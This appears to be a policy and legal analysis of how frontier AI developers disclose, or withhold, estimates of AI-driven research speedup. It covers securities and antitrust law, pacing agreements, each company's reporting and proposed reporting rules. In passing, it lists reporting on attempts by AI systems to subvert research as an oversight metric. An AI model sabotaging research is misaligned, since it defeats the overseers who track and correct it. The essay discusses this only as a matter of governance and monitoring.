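OpenAI has put its plans to go public on hold. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called going public this year "ill-advised" because of concerns about AI safety, according to NPR's *AI giant Anthropic files for an IPO that could break records* (2026). As a private company, OpenAI files no prospectus or quarterly reports, so it has no duty to describe known trends to the public. Section 11 and Regulation FD do not apply to it either.

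Rule 10b-5 applies to private AI developers because it also covers private sales of shares. If OpenAI told investors in a funding round that its speedup was 3x while its own analysts estimated 1.9x, those investors could sue. They can also protect themselves better than the public can, by asking for the estimate under a confidentiality agreement and writing a warranty into the contract. Unraveling may work well in these negotiations, since investors know what to ask for and can walk away if the developer won't answer.

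Employees are in a weaker position. A private company that gives its staff more than $10 million of shares in a year under the usual exemption must give them financial statements and a description of the risks, but not its internal forecasts. If the company buys shares back from staff while hiding a high speedup, the employees who sell lose money and may have a claim under Rule 10b-5. This is one of the few situations in which a developer could be liable under securities law for making its research look slower than it is.

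## Applying antitrust law to sharing between rival developers

Securities law can force a developer to tell investors more than it wants to, while antitrust law can stop developers from telling one another their research speedups, even if all of them want to. Sharing this information could help them slow down, because a developer that knew its rivals were no faster would have less reason to rush, and an agreement to slow down achieves little if nobody can check who is keeping to it.

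Competition authorities worry about this sharing for nearly the same reasons. Suppose OpenAI plans to release a model in March because it expects one from Google in April. If Google tells OpenAI that its research is going slowly and nothing will be ready before August, OpenAI can wait until July and keep selling its old model. Customers then get a better model four months late, even though the companies made no agreement.

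Sharing speedup figures can also help sustain a cartel. Suppose two developers agree to slow their research. If one secretly speeds up again, it earns an extra $100 million a month until the other notices. The agreement then collapses, costing the cheater $600 million. If the other developer takes nine months to notice, cheating brings in $900 million and is worthwhile. If the two share their speedup figures every month, cheating brings in only $100 million, so both keep to the agreement. The monthly exchange supports the agreement equally well whether the developers are slowing down for safety or to save money.

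### How American courts judge an exchange of information

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing, as illegal "per se", meaning whatever their effects. They judge most exchanges of information under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

In *United States v. Container Corporation* (1969), 18 makers of cardboard boxes told one another, on request, the latest prices they had quoted to particular customers. Together they shipped about 90% of the boxes in the southeastern United States. They had not agreed on what to charge, but the Supreme Court found the exchange illegal because there were few sellers, their boxes were interchangeable, and sharing prices kept them close together.

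In principle, the Court was more lenient in *United States v. United States Gypsum* (1978), where plasterboard makers telephoned one another to check prices. It held that such exchanges are not automatically illegal, since they can make a market more efficient, and told judges to look mainly at the structure of the industry and the nature of the information.

In *Todd v. Exxon* (2001), an employee sued oil companies that had surveyed one another's pay for managers and technical staff. Sonia Sotomayor, then an appeals court judge, let the case go ahead. She considered how current and specific the data were, and whether the public could see them. The companies' employees couldn't see the data, so they couldn't use the surveys to bargain for better pay.

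| What courts look at | More suspicious | Less suspicious | Research speedups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market | Few sellers, interchangeable products | Many sellers, varied products | Few leading developers, but their models differ and change quickly |
| Age of the data | Current figures and plans | Old figures | A figure a few months old may still show who is ahead |
| Detail | Named companies | Averages | An average of three figures hides little |
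| Readers | Only the companies involved | Everyone | Depends on how developers share them |

Frontier AI is concentrated enough to worry a court, but its products change quickly, which makes tacit collusion harder to sustain than it was for the box makers. Information about a past research speedup is also less sensitive than a price or a release date. Sharing a forecast of future speedups is riskier, because rivals can use it to estimate when the next model will arrive.

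### The missing safe zones

Companies used to have clearer guidance. In 1996, the Justice Department and the FTC issued policy statements for health care, which other industries also used as a guide. The agencies said they would not normally challenge a survey of prices or wages if a third party ran it, the data was more than three months old, and each statistic combined figures from at least five companies, with no company counting for more than 25%. The Justice Department withdrew the statements in February 2023, and the FTC followed in July.

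In December 2024 the two agencies also withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, issued in 2000. The guidelines included a safe zone for collaborations whose members held no more than 20% of the market, and another for joint research when at least three other independent groups could do similar work. According to the law firm Cadwalader, the agencies explained that the guidelines relied on outdated methods and did not reflect later court decisions.

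AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* reports that nothing had replaced the guidelines by July 2026. The agencies had opened an inquiry in February, with comments due by 24 April (DLA Piper, 2026), and the FTC listed information and data sharing among the possible subjects for new guidance. One submission suggested a safe zone for research collaborations with up to 25% of the market, but the leading AI developers' combined share would probably exceed that limit.

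The withdrawals did not make any exchange illegal, and courts still apply the same precedents. But a company can no longer cite the agencies' statement that they would not take action against it.

### European rules on strategic data

European Union law is stricter about sharing plans. Under Article 101 of the EU's main treaty, authorities can treat some exchanges of information as restrictions "by object", without having to prove any effect on the market. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines put exchanges about pricing intentions, production capacity and future product features in this group. Its 2011 guidelines listed research programmes and their results as strategic data, and a research speedup fits that description well.

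A single conversation between rivals can be enough to break competition law, as the EU's Court of Justice held in *T-Mobile Netherlands* (2009). Authorities presume that a company that receives a rival's plans will use them unless it publicly objects or reports the exchange, so a research head who only listens is also at risk.

The closest European precedent to an agreement on the pace of AI research involves diesel cars. In 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler, at meetings of technical staff, not to compete on cleaning exhaust gases better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by revealing the cartel. The companies had restricted technical development without fixing any prices. An AI agreement would aim to make products safer, whereas the carmakers' agreement left cars dirtier, but developers would have to persuade the Commission of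 this difference.

### When an announcement becomes an invitation

A developer can publish its own speedup without anyone's permission, but it risks antitrust action if it uses a public statement to propose a deal to a rival. In 2004 the chief executive of Valassis, one of two American publishers of newspaper coupon inserts, told investors on an earnings call that his company would stop undercutting its rival on price, and would resume the price war if the rival did not do the same. The FTC treated this as an invitation to collude, and Valassis settled in 2006. The FTC can act against such an invitation under the FTC Act even if nobody accepts it.

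"AI made our research 1.9 times as fast last year" contains no offer to limit speedups if a rival does too, while "We will stay below 2x as long as Google does" comes much closer to one. Anthropic wrote in an essay on recursive self-improvement, quoted by the legal site Lawfare, that it expected to "slow down or temporarily pause" if other frontier developers verifiably did the same.

Unlike Valassis, Anthropic was also arguing for public policy in its statement. Under the Supreme Court's Noerr-Pennington doctrine, companies can jointly or individually ask the government for rules that would limit competition. The doctrine does not cover a private deal made alongside such a request.

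### Four ways to share the same figure

Suppose three developers have research speedups of 1.8x, 1.9x and 2.3x and want some of this information to reach the others.

The riskiest arrangement is for research heads to tell one another how much their research has sped up, because each developer learns its rivals' current figures and customers learn nothing. The research heads can also easily move from discussing research speed to discussing when their next models will be ready. If two of the developers then delay their launches, an email about the exchange could become evidence of an agreement.

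**A trade body passes the figures on.** Lawyers can set the agenda and keep a record, but the law can still treat an association's rules and decisions as agreements between its members. If the association circulates speedups of 1.8x, 1.9x and 2.3x with the developers' names attached, members learn as much as they would by telephoning each other. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already use the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit, to share information about Chinese competitors copying their models, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). Asked about that work in Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026), the Justice Department's acting antitrust chief said only that his division monitors such matters. The forum includes Amazon, Meta and Microsoft but not SpaceXAI or any start-up, according to the site Just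 Security, so outsiders could complain that it helps the largest companies.

If a third party publishes only the average speedup, the public learns that it is 2.0x. The developer at 2.3x can use its own figure to work out that the other two average 1.85x. If the developer at 1.9x has already published its speedup, the one at 2.3x can also work out that the third is at exactly 1.8x.

The old rule requiring at least five contributors would help, but there are barely five frontier developers, and weighting the average by computing power could push one developer's share above the 25% limit. A range published several months late would reveal less. METR could compile it, since several developers already give it private information. Even so, aggregating the data would not rule out an antitrust case. In 2023 the Justice Department sued Agri Stats, a data company, alleging that its detailed reports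 helped meat processors to coordinate.

**Each developer tells a government agency.** This is the least risky arrangement, because a developer that reports to an agency makes no agreement with its rivals. The risk returns if officials pass the figures on or encourage a private deal. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies argued that officials had known about and approved of their scheme to support petrol prices. The Supreme Court held that this did not excuse them, because Congress had not authorised the scheme. Some lawmakers want to make such reports compulsory. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a reworked House bill that would add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement.

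### Protections and their limits

A company can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a plan, or ask the FTC for an advisory opinion. Both often take months, according to Just Security, but the agencies can work faster. In 2020 they promised to answer requests about the Covid-19 pandemic within seven days. Mondaq's legal analysis *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* notes that a favourable letter doesn't bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs, although a court may find it persuasive.

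Private suits are a large part of the risk because successful plaintiffs normally receive three times their losses. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act limits this to actual losses for joint research ventures that notify the agencies in time, and guarantees that courts will judge those ventures under the rule of reason. If an exchange cost customers $200 million, the companies would owe $200 million instead of $600 million. But the act doesn't protect members who share cost or sales information that the venture doesn't need, and it generally excludes agreements that restrict members' other research. It might therefore cover developers that jointly build a test for measuring speedups, but it almost certainly wouldn't cover an agreement to keep their speedups below 2x.

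The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 contains an antitrust exemption for sharing information about cyber threats and defences, but it does not cover research speedups. Congress has extended the act only to 11 December 2026, though the House has passed a defence bill that would extend it through 2035, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*.

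### The argument over pacing

These questions became urgent in September 2026, when Amodei proposed that AI companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. He acknowledged that some of this would be "legally challenging" and need government support. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* quotes him as writing that the government would have to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

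Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that courts could view an agreement to slow development as restricting output or innovation. A safety motive would not be enough to make such an agreement lawful. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) recounts that the Supreme Court rejected the argument that price competition between engineers was unsafe, calling that argument "a frontal assault" on the basic policy of the antitrust laws.

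FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an antitrust exemption, because the two together could protect them from challengers. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller developer Cohere, also objected to a few commercially aligned companies writing the rules behind a waiver. Jonathan Kanter, who led the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, thought legitimate safety and security work was already legal and so needed no exemption.

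OpenAI took a similar view of its own safety talks with Anthropic and Google. Its policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the talks had been going on for several weeks and that he saw no need for a waiver, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. He and Amodei may not disagree, since companies can discuss how to contain a dangerous agent without agreeing on how fast to build the next one.

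Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposed a narrower exemption. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* reports that it would cover information about cyber and biological threats, loss of control over AI, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. Information about a research speedup might qualify if developers shared it as evidence about loss of control, but an agreement to slow down goes beyond sharing information. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. The Senate had not begun debating that bill by early November.

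By the end of November, Amodei was asking Congress for "a speed limit on recursive self-improvement", in a post that the conservative blog Hot Air quoted in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026). A limit set by law would avoid much of the antitrust problem, because companies that obey a statute have not made an agreement with one another.

### Whether antitrust is an excuse

Some critics think the companies exaggerate the obstacle. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse". Stanley Woodward, who oversees the Justice Department's antitrust division, said on 17 September that any frontier developer with a concern would get a meeting, but none had asked for one (Perfil, *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*). That was only five days after Amodei's essay, and by 7 October AI companies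 had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

An agreement on pace carries real legal risk, and cautious lawyers might advise against even a lawful exchange of information. Another analysis in Lawfare argues that the perceived risk of enforcement alone can deter companies from cooperating. The April work against model copying suggests that this deterrent is weaker when sharing also protects the companies' profits.

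Antitrust law is a poor reason for keeping a speedup from the public, because a developer can publish a past figure, with its method and margin of error, without discussing it with a rival. Anthropic did not need the excuse when it redacted METR's report, because it openly said the material could help other developers. A developer that does blame antitrust for its silence could ask the Justice Department for a business review letter on a specific plan to share speedups. The department normally publishes both the request and its answer, so outsiders could see whether the developer had asked.

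## Comparing the predictions with what each developer has disclosed

A developer worried about rivals is predicted to hide how it sped up its research, while one worried about regulators is predicted to hide how large the speedup was. The table gives the predicted pattern of disclosure for each condition, assuming nothing else discourages the developer from publishing.

| Condition | Predicted outcome | Sign that the prediction is wrong |
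|---|---|---|
| The developer knows its speedup | Full reporting | It keeps a high, checkable figure to itself |
| It doesn't know its speedup | Silence about the speedup, perhaps with activity measures | Its own records contain an estimate |
| Outsiders can check the figure | Full reporting | It turns down a check that would cost it little |
| Nobody can check the figure | Partial disclosure, mostly in vague words | Its precise claims repeatedly prove accurate |
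| Rivals would gain a lot | Partial disclosure: the figure without its causes | It publishes causes that rivals could use |
| Rivals would gain little | Full reporting | It withholds methods that rivals already have |
| Regulators would react to a high figure | Full reporting of a low speedup, silence or vagueness about a high one | It volunteers a high figure while officials are deciding on new duties |
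| Regulators wouldn't react | Full reporting of a high speedup | It publishes a low figure but withholds a high one |
| It is about to sell shares | Fuller reporting of a high speedup before the sale | It withholds good news that the publicity rules allow |
| It has no sale planned | Partial disclosure or silence | It publishes detailed reports regularly anyway |

The first two conditions matter most because they determine whether the developer has a credible figure to publish. The other three can have opposing effects on disclosure. A developer that is about to sell shares, has a useful secret and faces new rules will probably disclose partially, but so will developers in many other positions. Which items a developer leaves out is therefore more informative than whether it leaves any out.

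### Anthropic

Anthropic's disclosures fit the row about rivals best. Anthropic had an estimate, METR could check much of the evidence, and the public was given a speedup multiple but not most of the causes behind it. The row about regulators fits the August wording of "less than a factor of 2", but it fits badly with Anthropic's declaration in November that it had met its own threshold. The table also predicts fuller reporting for the share sale, but the prospectus contained no multiple. Legal liability for errors is enough to explain the omission.

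Fear of rivals doesn't explain everything Anthropic has left out. Naam made little use of Anthropic's data when comparing AI's performance on real work because the company had not released data as detailed and high-quality as OpenAI's. OpenAI evidently thought that publishing its agents' success rates would not reveal much to rivals. Anthropic may judge the risk differently, or it may not have comparable data that it trusts.

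The analysis that Sam McCandlish promised in November is a good test of whether Anthropic withholds details because they would help rivals. If it gives causes that Anthropic had removed from METR's report, and those causes are still useful to rivals, then that explanation was wrong or the company has changed its mind. If it gives only a new speedup multiple, the result would fit that explanation, but also the simpler one that Anthropic dislikes publishing details.

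### OpenAI

OpenAI has done nearly the reverse, publishing a lot about how its researchers use AI but no speedup multiple for its research as a whole. Its two reports came out about ten weeks apart while its plans to go public were on hold, so the table's last prediction fails here.

Some of what OpenAI disclosed was awkward for a company trying to avoid regulation. In August, it restricted work on its Astra model after finding early evidence of dangerous cyber capabilities. OpenAI reported that the computing power allocated to Astra-class training experiments fell by a further 59.2% in the following week, but that allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop. Those percentages imply that total allocation in the workloads it analysed fell by only about 2%. An official could reasonably conclude that restricting one model does little to slow a developer down.

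OpenAI also asked who came up with the main ideas behind its recent models. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that researchers who worked on pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) credited people with every idea they considered central to GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said his main idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers working on later training stages and on safety monitoring credited people with all the ideas they named for both models.

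These answers provide evidence about the speedup that success rates can't, because choosing ideas is one of the slower parts of research to automate. But the method is weak, because researchers may forget where an idea came from and may prefer to credit themselves. In a separate poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the latest internal model to working with a mid-career engineer and a 2024 model. That shows how much they like the tool, but it doesn't show how many times faster research has become either.

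OpenAI probably hasn't published a speedup multiple because it has no figure it trusts. In September it called its measurement efforts preliminary and wrote that the easiest indicators to gather, such as the amount of code, are hard to interpret. Publishing first also helps OpenAI shape the reporting law it has called for.

A low multiple would fit too, since it might disappoint investors. But OpenAI published the growth rate of its internal capability index, which was only slightly faster than Epoch AI's trend for the field, and a company hiding a low speedup would have had good reason to withhold that rate. A high multiple and fear of officials would also fit, and nothing OpenAI has published rules this out. If an estimate made before November were found, the explanation that OpenAI had no figure would need revising.

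### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind has come closer than OpenAI to reporting the size of a speedup, and it indicated that the speedup was small. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the safety report for the company's October model, states in a heading that "There is no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". It then finds that some components of research are becoming automated but that humans remain involved.

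*Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026) reports that twelve senior managers and specialists answered the survey behind the assessment. AI wrote over 75% of Google DeepMind's production code. Staff handed 7.5% of pull requests (proposed code changes) entirely to agents in April and 11.9% in September. People still reviewed every change before release.

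The most useful figure comes from an internal index built from 92 tests. Google's models gained 0.091 points a month on the index before 1 April 2026 and 0.118 points a month afterwards, about 1.3 times as much, but the difference was not statistically significant. Google attributed Argon's above-trend score to more investment and computing power, not to help from AI.

The pace may have changed even though the difference is not statistically significant. Suppose the difference of 0.027 points a month has a standard error of 0.02. The 95% confidence interval then runs from a fall of 0.012 points to a rise of 0.066, so the new rate could be anywhere from about 0.9 to 1.7 times the old one. If the error is close to that size, a few months of data can't distinguish a stable pace from a large acceleration.

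Google's executives have sounded much more excited. The week Google opened Argon to the public, it released a video in which co-founder Sergey Brin said the company was starting on a path of recursive self-improvement, with Gemini models helping to build their successors. At the end of November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, attributed faster development to advances in self-improvement, according to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026). He gave no figure for the speedup, as unwire.hk's *AI 自我改進帶動 Gemini 能力躍升* (2026) notes.

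These statements can all be true. Kavukcuoglu spoke more than a month after the Argon report, when Google had newer models. An AI system can also help build its successor without speeding up the whole process much. Playtech's *Google DeepMind spune că AI începe să accelereze dezvoltarea altor AI* gives an example from AlphaEvolve, Google's system for discovering algorithms. AlphaEvolve made a 23% improvement to a calculation used in training Gemini, but this cut training time by only about 1%. If 23% means 1.23 times as fast, the calculation originally took only about 5% of the training time.

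Still, one would expect this difference in tone from a company addressing two audiences. Officials and safety researchers read a long safety report, while customers and investors are more likely to see an interview. A high figure would also matter under Google DeepMind's own *Frontier Safety Framework*, which defines critical capability levels for risks from automated machine learning research.

The simplest explanation is that Google's research had sped up less than Anthropic's by October, and that Google was comfortable saying so. Google had reason to publish for both officials and investors, but a company writing mainly for investors would probably have emphasized the 1.3x figure more. In a passage thezvi quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google said it expanded its reporting because navigating the risks of fast-improving models requires "greater transparency and accountability to the public".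 He also found some spin elsewhere in the report, where Google compared Argon to whichever older model made it look better.

An internal estimate from October far above 1.3x would be strong evidence against the simple explanation. In the meantime, analysts shouldn't treat Google as a silent developer.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

A wider comparison suggests that openness about speedups is different from openness in general. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) gave 13 companies scores out of 100 for what they disclosed about the resources behind their flagship model, the model itself, and its use after release. They asked companies for transparency reports, and gathered the information themselves for six that they scored without one, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI. Companies could then respond to their scores.

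| Group | Companies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Top | IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs | 78 |
| Middle | Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba | 36 |
| Bottom | Mistral, Midjourney, xAI | 15 |

IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. Meta lost 29 points, which halved its score, while OpenAI lost 14, Google 6 and Anthropic 5. The researchers changed the indicators between the two editions, which may explain part of the fall. But some companies did stop publishing information they had previously disclosed. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

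Anthropic disclosed enough to satisfy almost every indicator in the index that OpenAI satisfied, plus some that OpenAI did not. But Naam found OpenAI's data on research automation better, so an analyst who used the index to predict which company would publish more about its agents' success rates would have picked the wrong one.

The index does support one part of disclosure theory. The three most transparent companies all sell mainly to businesses, and business customers are more likely than consumers to know what to ask a supplier. The five large developers from the Frontier Model Forum that Wan and colleagues scored all ended up in the middle, some way from the full disclosure that unraveling predicts. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low score but gain little from a high one.

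Companies that prepared their own reports and engaged more with the researchers scored considerably higher, so a low score may partly reflect a company's unwillingness to fill in forms.

### Meta, xAI and DeepSeek

A low transparency score doesn't show whether a company has published anything about its research speedup. Meta, xAI and the Chinese developer DeepSeek may have published something, so for them the table is more useful for making predictions than for explaining silence. Readers can check those predictions against each company's model documentation.

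**Meta** earns most of its money from advertising, so a speedup is less likely to be material to its investors than to Anthropic's. It has given METR private information about its internal use of AI, which suggests that it objects more to public disclosure than to private disclosure. The table predicts that Meta will disclose activity measures publicly and more detail privately. If Meta published a speedup multiple and the methods behind it, both the rival explanation and the regulator explanation would look wrong. A company that wants to convince researchers and investors that it is catching up might publish a high multiple anyway.

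**xAI** belongs to SpaceX, which sold shares in June. The sale should encourage disclosure, but less than at Anthropic, because AI is only part of SpaceX's business. xAI would most likely make vague claims of faster progress and give few figures that a court could test. Its score of 14 on the transparency index is consistent with a general preference for saying little. If xAI has that preference, its silence about research speedups would reveal almost nothing about their size. A detailed, dated speedup report from xAI would be the clearest evidence against this reading.

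**DeepSeek** lets anyone download its flagship model, so outsiders can test it without the company's permission. Developers of open models are not always open about other things. Wan and colleagues found that three of the most influential, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, averaged only 30 for transparency. American investors and officials also have less influence over DeepSeek than over its American rivals. If DeepSeek wants others to adopt its models, it has more reason to publish useful methods than a speedup figure, the reverse of what Anthropic has done. If DeepSeek published a speedup figure but withheld its methods, that would count against this prediction. Chinese officials may want to know the figure too, and DeepSeek could tell them privately.

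The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) again graded Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind above the other companies. Its criteria included information sharing, and its company survey had three questions on how developers use models internally. Answers to such questions would be a good place to look for activity measures from the other developers. Like the transparency scores, the overall grades don't measure speedups.

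### How much to infer from one silence

An analyst can update on a developer's silence, for example on the fact that OpenAI has not published a multiple for its research speedup. Suppose the analyst initially thinks there is a 30% chance that the speedup is below 1.5x, a 40% chance that it is between 1.5x and 2x, and a 30% chance that it is above 2x. Suppose also that there is a 40% chance that OpenAI has no estimate to publish, whatever its true speedup.

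Suppose OpenAI cares mainly about investors and there is a 40% chance that it has no estimate. If it does have one, we assume it would withhold a low estimate 90% of the time, a middling one 50% of the time and a high one 10% of the time. The chance of silence is then 94% for a low speedup (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.9), 70% for a middling one and 46% for a high one.

By Bayes' theorem, the analyst multiplies each starting probability by the chance of silence and divides by the total:

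0.3 × 0.94 / (0.3 × 0.94 + 0.4 × 0.70 + 0.3 × 0.46) = 0.40

Silence therefore raises the chance of a low speedup from 30% to 40%. If OpenAI cares mainly about officials, it is more likely to withhold a high speedup than a low one, so silence lowers the chance of a low speedup.

| What OpenAI tends to withhold | Below 1.5x | 1.5x to 2x | Above 2x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before considering silence | 30% | 40% | 30% |
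| Low estimates, because of investors | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| High estimates, because of officials | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| Both low and high estimates (90% each) | 33% | 33% | 33% |

An analyst who doesn't know which audience OpenAI cares about can learn almost nothing from its silence. Silence is more informative if OpenAI definitely has an estimate of its speedup. In the investor case, the chance of a low speedup would then rise to 54%, and the chance of a high one would drop to 6%.

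OpenAI's disclosures can matter more than its omissions. If the modest growth of its capability index is three times as likely with a low speedup as with a high one, and twice as likely with a middling speedup as with a high one, the probabilities in the last row of the table become 50% for low, 33% for middling and 17% for high. These ratios are guesses, and the index has its own problems, but readers who disagree can substitute other numbers and see how much the probabilities change.

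An analyst should be careful about repeating the calculation for a second silent developer and adding the results together. If both developers are silent because they fear the same regulator, the second silence provides little further evidence.

### Too few developers and too many motives

Five yes-or-no conditions make 32 combinations, and six developers can cover at most six, which is too few for any statistical test to separate the causes. Several conditions also changed at once. Between August and November, Anthropic had to deal with new models, an outside review, a share sale and its own safety threshold.

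In most disclosure models, firms care only about money, but people at these companies have other motives too. OpenAI says AI must be democratically governed to benefit all of humanity, which requires an informed public. If its leaders believe this, they should publish some figures even when doing so costs the company money. Anyone relying on a purely financial model would misread those figures as an attempt to impress someone.

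Recruitment could also encourage disclosure. Researchers choosing between employers may care how many agents each one provides, so OpenAI's figures on agent spending can also help it recruit. Google DeepMind's Vihan Jain wrote on X that self-improvement accelerates when a team asks for access to Argon instead of more chips. His message is appealing to researchers, but it doesn't include a speedup figure that they could check.

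Employees can also put pressure on a company, because they know roughly how fast research is going and may object to a public statement that contradicts what they see, or talk to outsiders themselves. *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* reports that specialists at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind told Gladstone AI that full recursive self-improvement would begin in three to twelve months, or possibly sooner. Google's safety report, published at about the same time, rated the risk from AI-accelerated research as low for now. The two don't strictly conflict, because the staff were forecasting and Google was assessing the present, but someone who read only the safety report would have been much less worried.

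*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) described the evidence on research automation as almost fully dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". It also found that experts interpret the same evidence differently because they disagree about how AI research works, so more data would help only to a limited extent.

Comparing a developer with its own past avoids some of these problems, since its mission and culture usually change more slowly than its figures. OpenAI has now reported twice on much the same measures. If a third report left out task success rates but still included agent spending, readers could infer more from that omission than from the absence of a multiple OpenAI has never published.

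## Matching a reporting rule to the reason for silence

A law requiring developers to publish their research speedups will produce little useful information if the developers have never measured them or if nobody can check the published figures. So officials need to know why a figure is missing before they write a rule requiring it.

| Why the public has no reliable figure | Rule that would help | Rule that would not |
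|---|---|---|
| Rivals would gain from it | Confidential reports to officials, or industry aggregates | Heavier fines for false claims |
| The developer has never estimated it | A duty to measure, using a common definition | A promise of confidentiality |
| Nobody can check it | Audits, with penalties for false figures | More frequent publication |
| A high figure brings new duties | Duties that depend on something else, or on several indicators | A stricter threshold |

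### When rivals would use the figure

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan and colleagues proposed 14 metrics and rated how sensitive each would be. They rated staff surveys low, computing's share of research spending moderate, and the breakdown of computing power by activity high. They want governments to set up confidential reporting for four metrics: computing's share of research spending, the breakdown of computing power, AI's part in high-stakes decisions, and attempts by AI systems to subvert research. Governments might publish only industry-wide aggregates. Developers also run less antitrust risk when they report to an agency than when they pool figures themselves.

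*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists ways to protect secrets when companies report on models they use for their own research, including short delays, high-level summaries, confidentiality agreements and private reports to regulators. If a developer publishes only that the share of its computing power running internal models rose from 20% to 40%, rivals can tell that it is betting on automation, even though they don't learn how many chips it has. Charnock and colleagues warn that such news could push rivals to speed up too. Reporting the figure confidentially to a regulator avoids this.

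The speedup multiple needs less protection than the breakdown of its causes, since rivals could do little with a figure like METR's 1.9x. A sensible rule would require developers to publish the multiple with its margin of error and send the breakdown to officials.

In November, OpenAI published more sensitive information, a record of its pretraining progress going back to GPT-3.5. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted that this "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand", according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. He thought the urgency of shared safety measures outweighed that concern. This makes it harder for a developer to argue that even its headline speedup multiple is too sensitive to publish.

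### When there is no figure

In its November report, OpenAI wanted every lab to have a duty to track and publish signs of recursive self-improvement. The duty to track matters as much as the duty to publish, because a developer that only had to publish what it measured would have a reason to avoid measuring these signs.

None of Chan and colleagues' 14 metrics directly measures a speedup, however. Compute efficiency, meaning how much less computing power it takes each year to reach a given score, comes closest. A developer that used to halve the requirement every year but cut it to a quarter this year has made two years' progress in one. The figure doesn't show whether AI, better data or larger training runs were responsible. Computing's share of research spending is no clearer, because it also rises when a developer pays for a bigger training run. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend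 reading the metrics together.

A legal definition of research speedup would have to specify the baseline period, the models, the tests and the method for separating AI's contribution from everything else. METR's estimate for Anthropic was 1.9x using the company's own models and 1.4x using models from all developers. If the law let developers choose which models to use, two developers with identical progress could honestly report those two numbers.

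OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, from September, calls for common measurements across countries. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI*, the standards could cover progress towards self-improvement but would not automatically lead to licensing or mandatory pre-release reviews.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) recommends that policymakers consider requiring standardised reports to governments and outside auditors. Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark are among the paper's 22 authors, so the idea has some support inside the companies that would have to report. The reports could cover the pace of algorithmic improvement, the fraction of research contributions that AI makes, and how a developer divides its research spending between people, experiments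 and running AI researchers.

Researchers need that spending split to estimate *r*, the returns to research effort. Once AI does all the research, better AI amounts to a larger research workforce, but further improvements also become harder to find. If *r* is above 1, the larger workforce outweighs the added difficulty and progress accelerates. If it is below 1, progress slows. Chan, Winter and colleagues cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 from three subfields of AI, with substantial uncertainty. Officials have good reason to collect both a speedup figure, which describes research today, and *r*, which bears on whether research will keep accelerating.

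### When nobody can check it

Charnock and colleagues concede that outsiders would struggle to verify a developer's report, but think developers have only weak incentives to mislead because regulators could later use the written record against them. That seems too optimistic for speedups, because outsiders learned how close Anthropic's "less than a factor of 2" was to 2 only because METR saw the private version.

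Fines work poorly without audits. If a false figure is worth $200 million to a developer and officials have a 10% chance of catching it, the fine must exceed $2 billion to make lying unprofitable. If an audit raises the chance to 80%, a fine of just over $250 million is enough. California's SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation.

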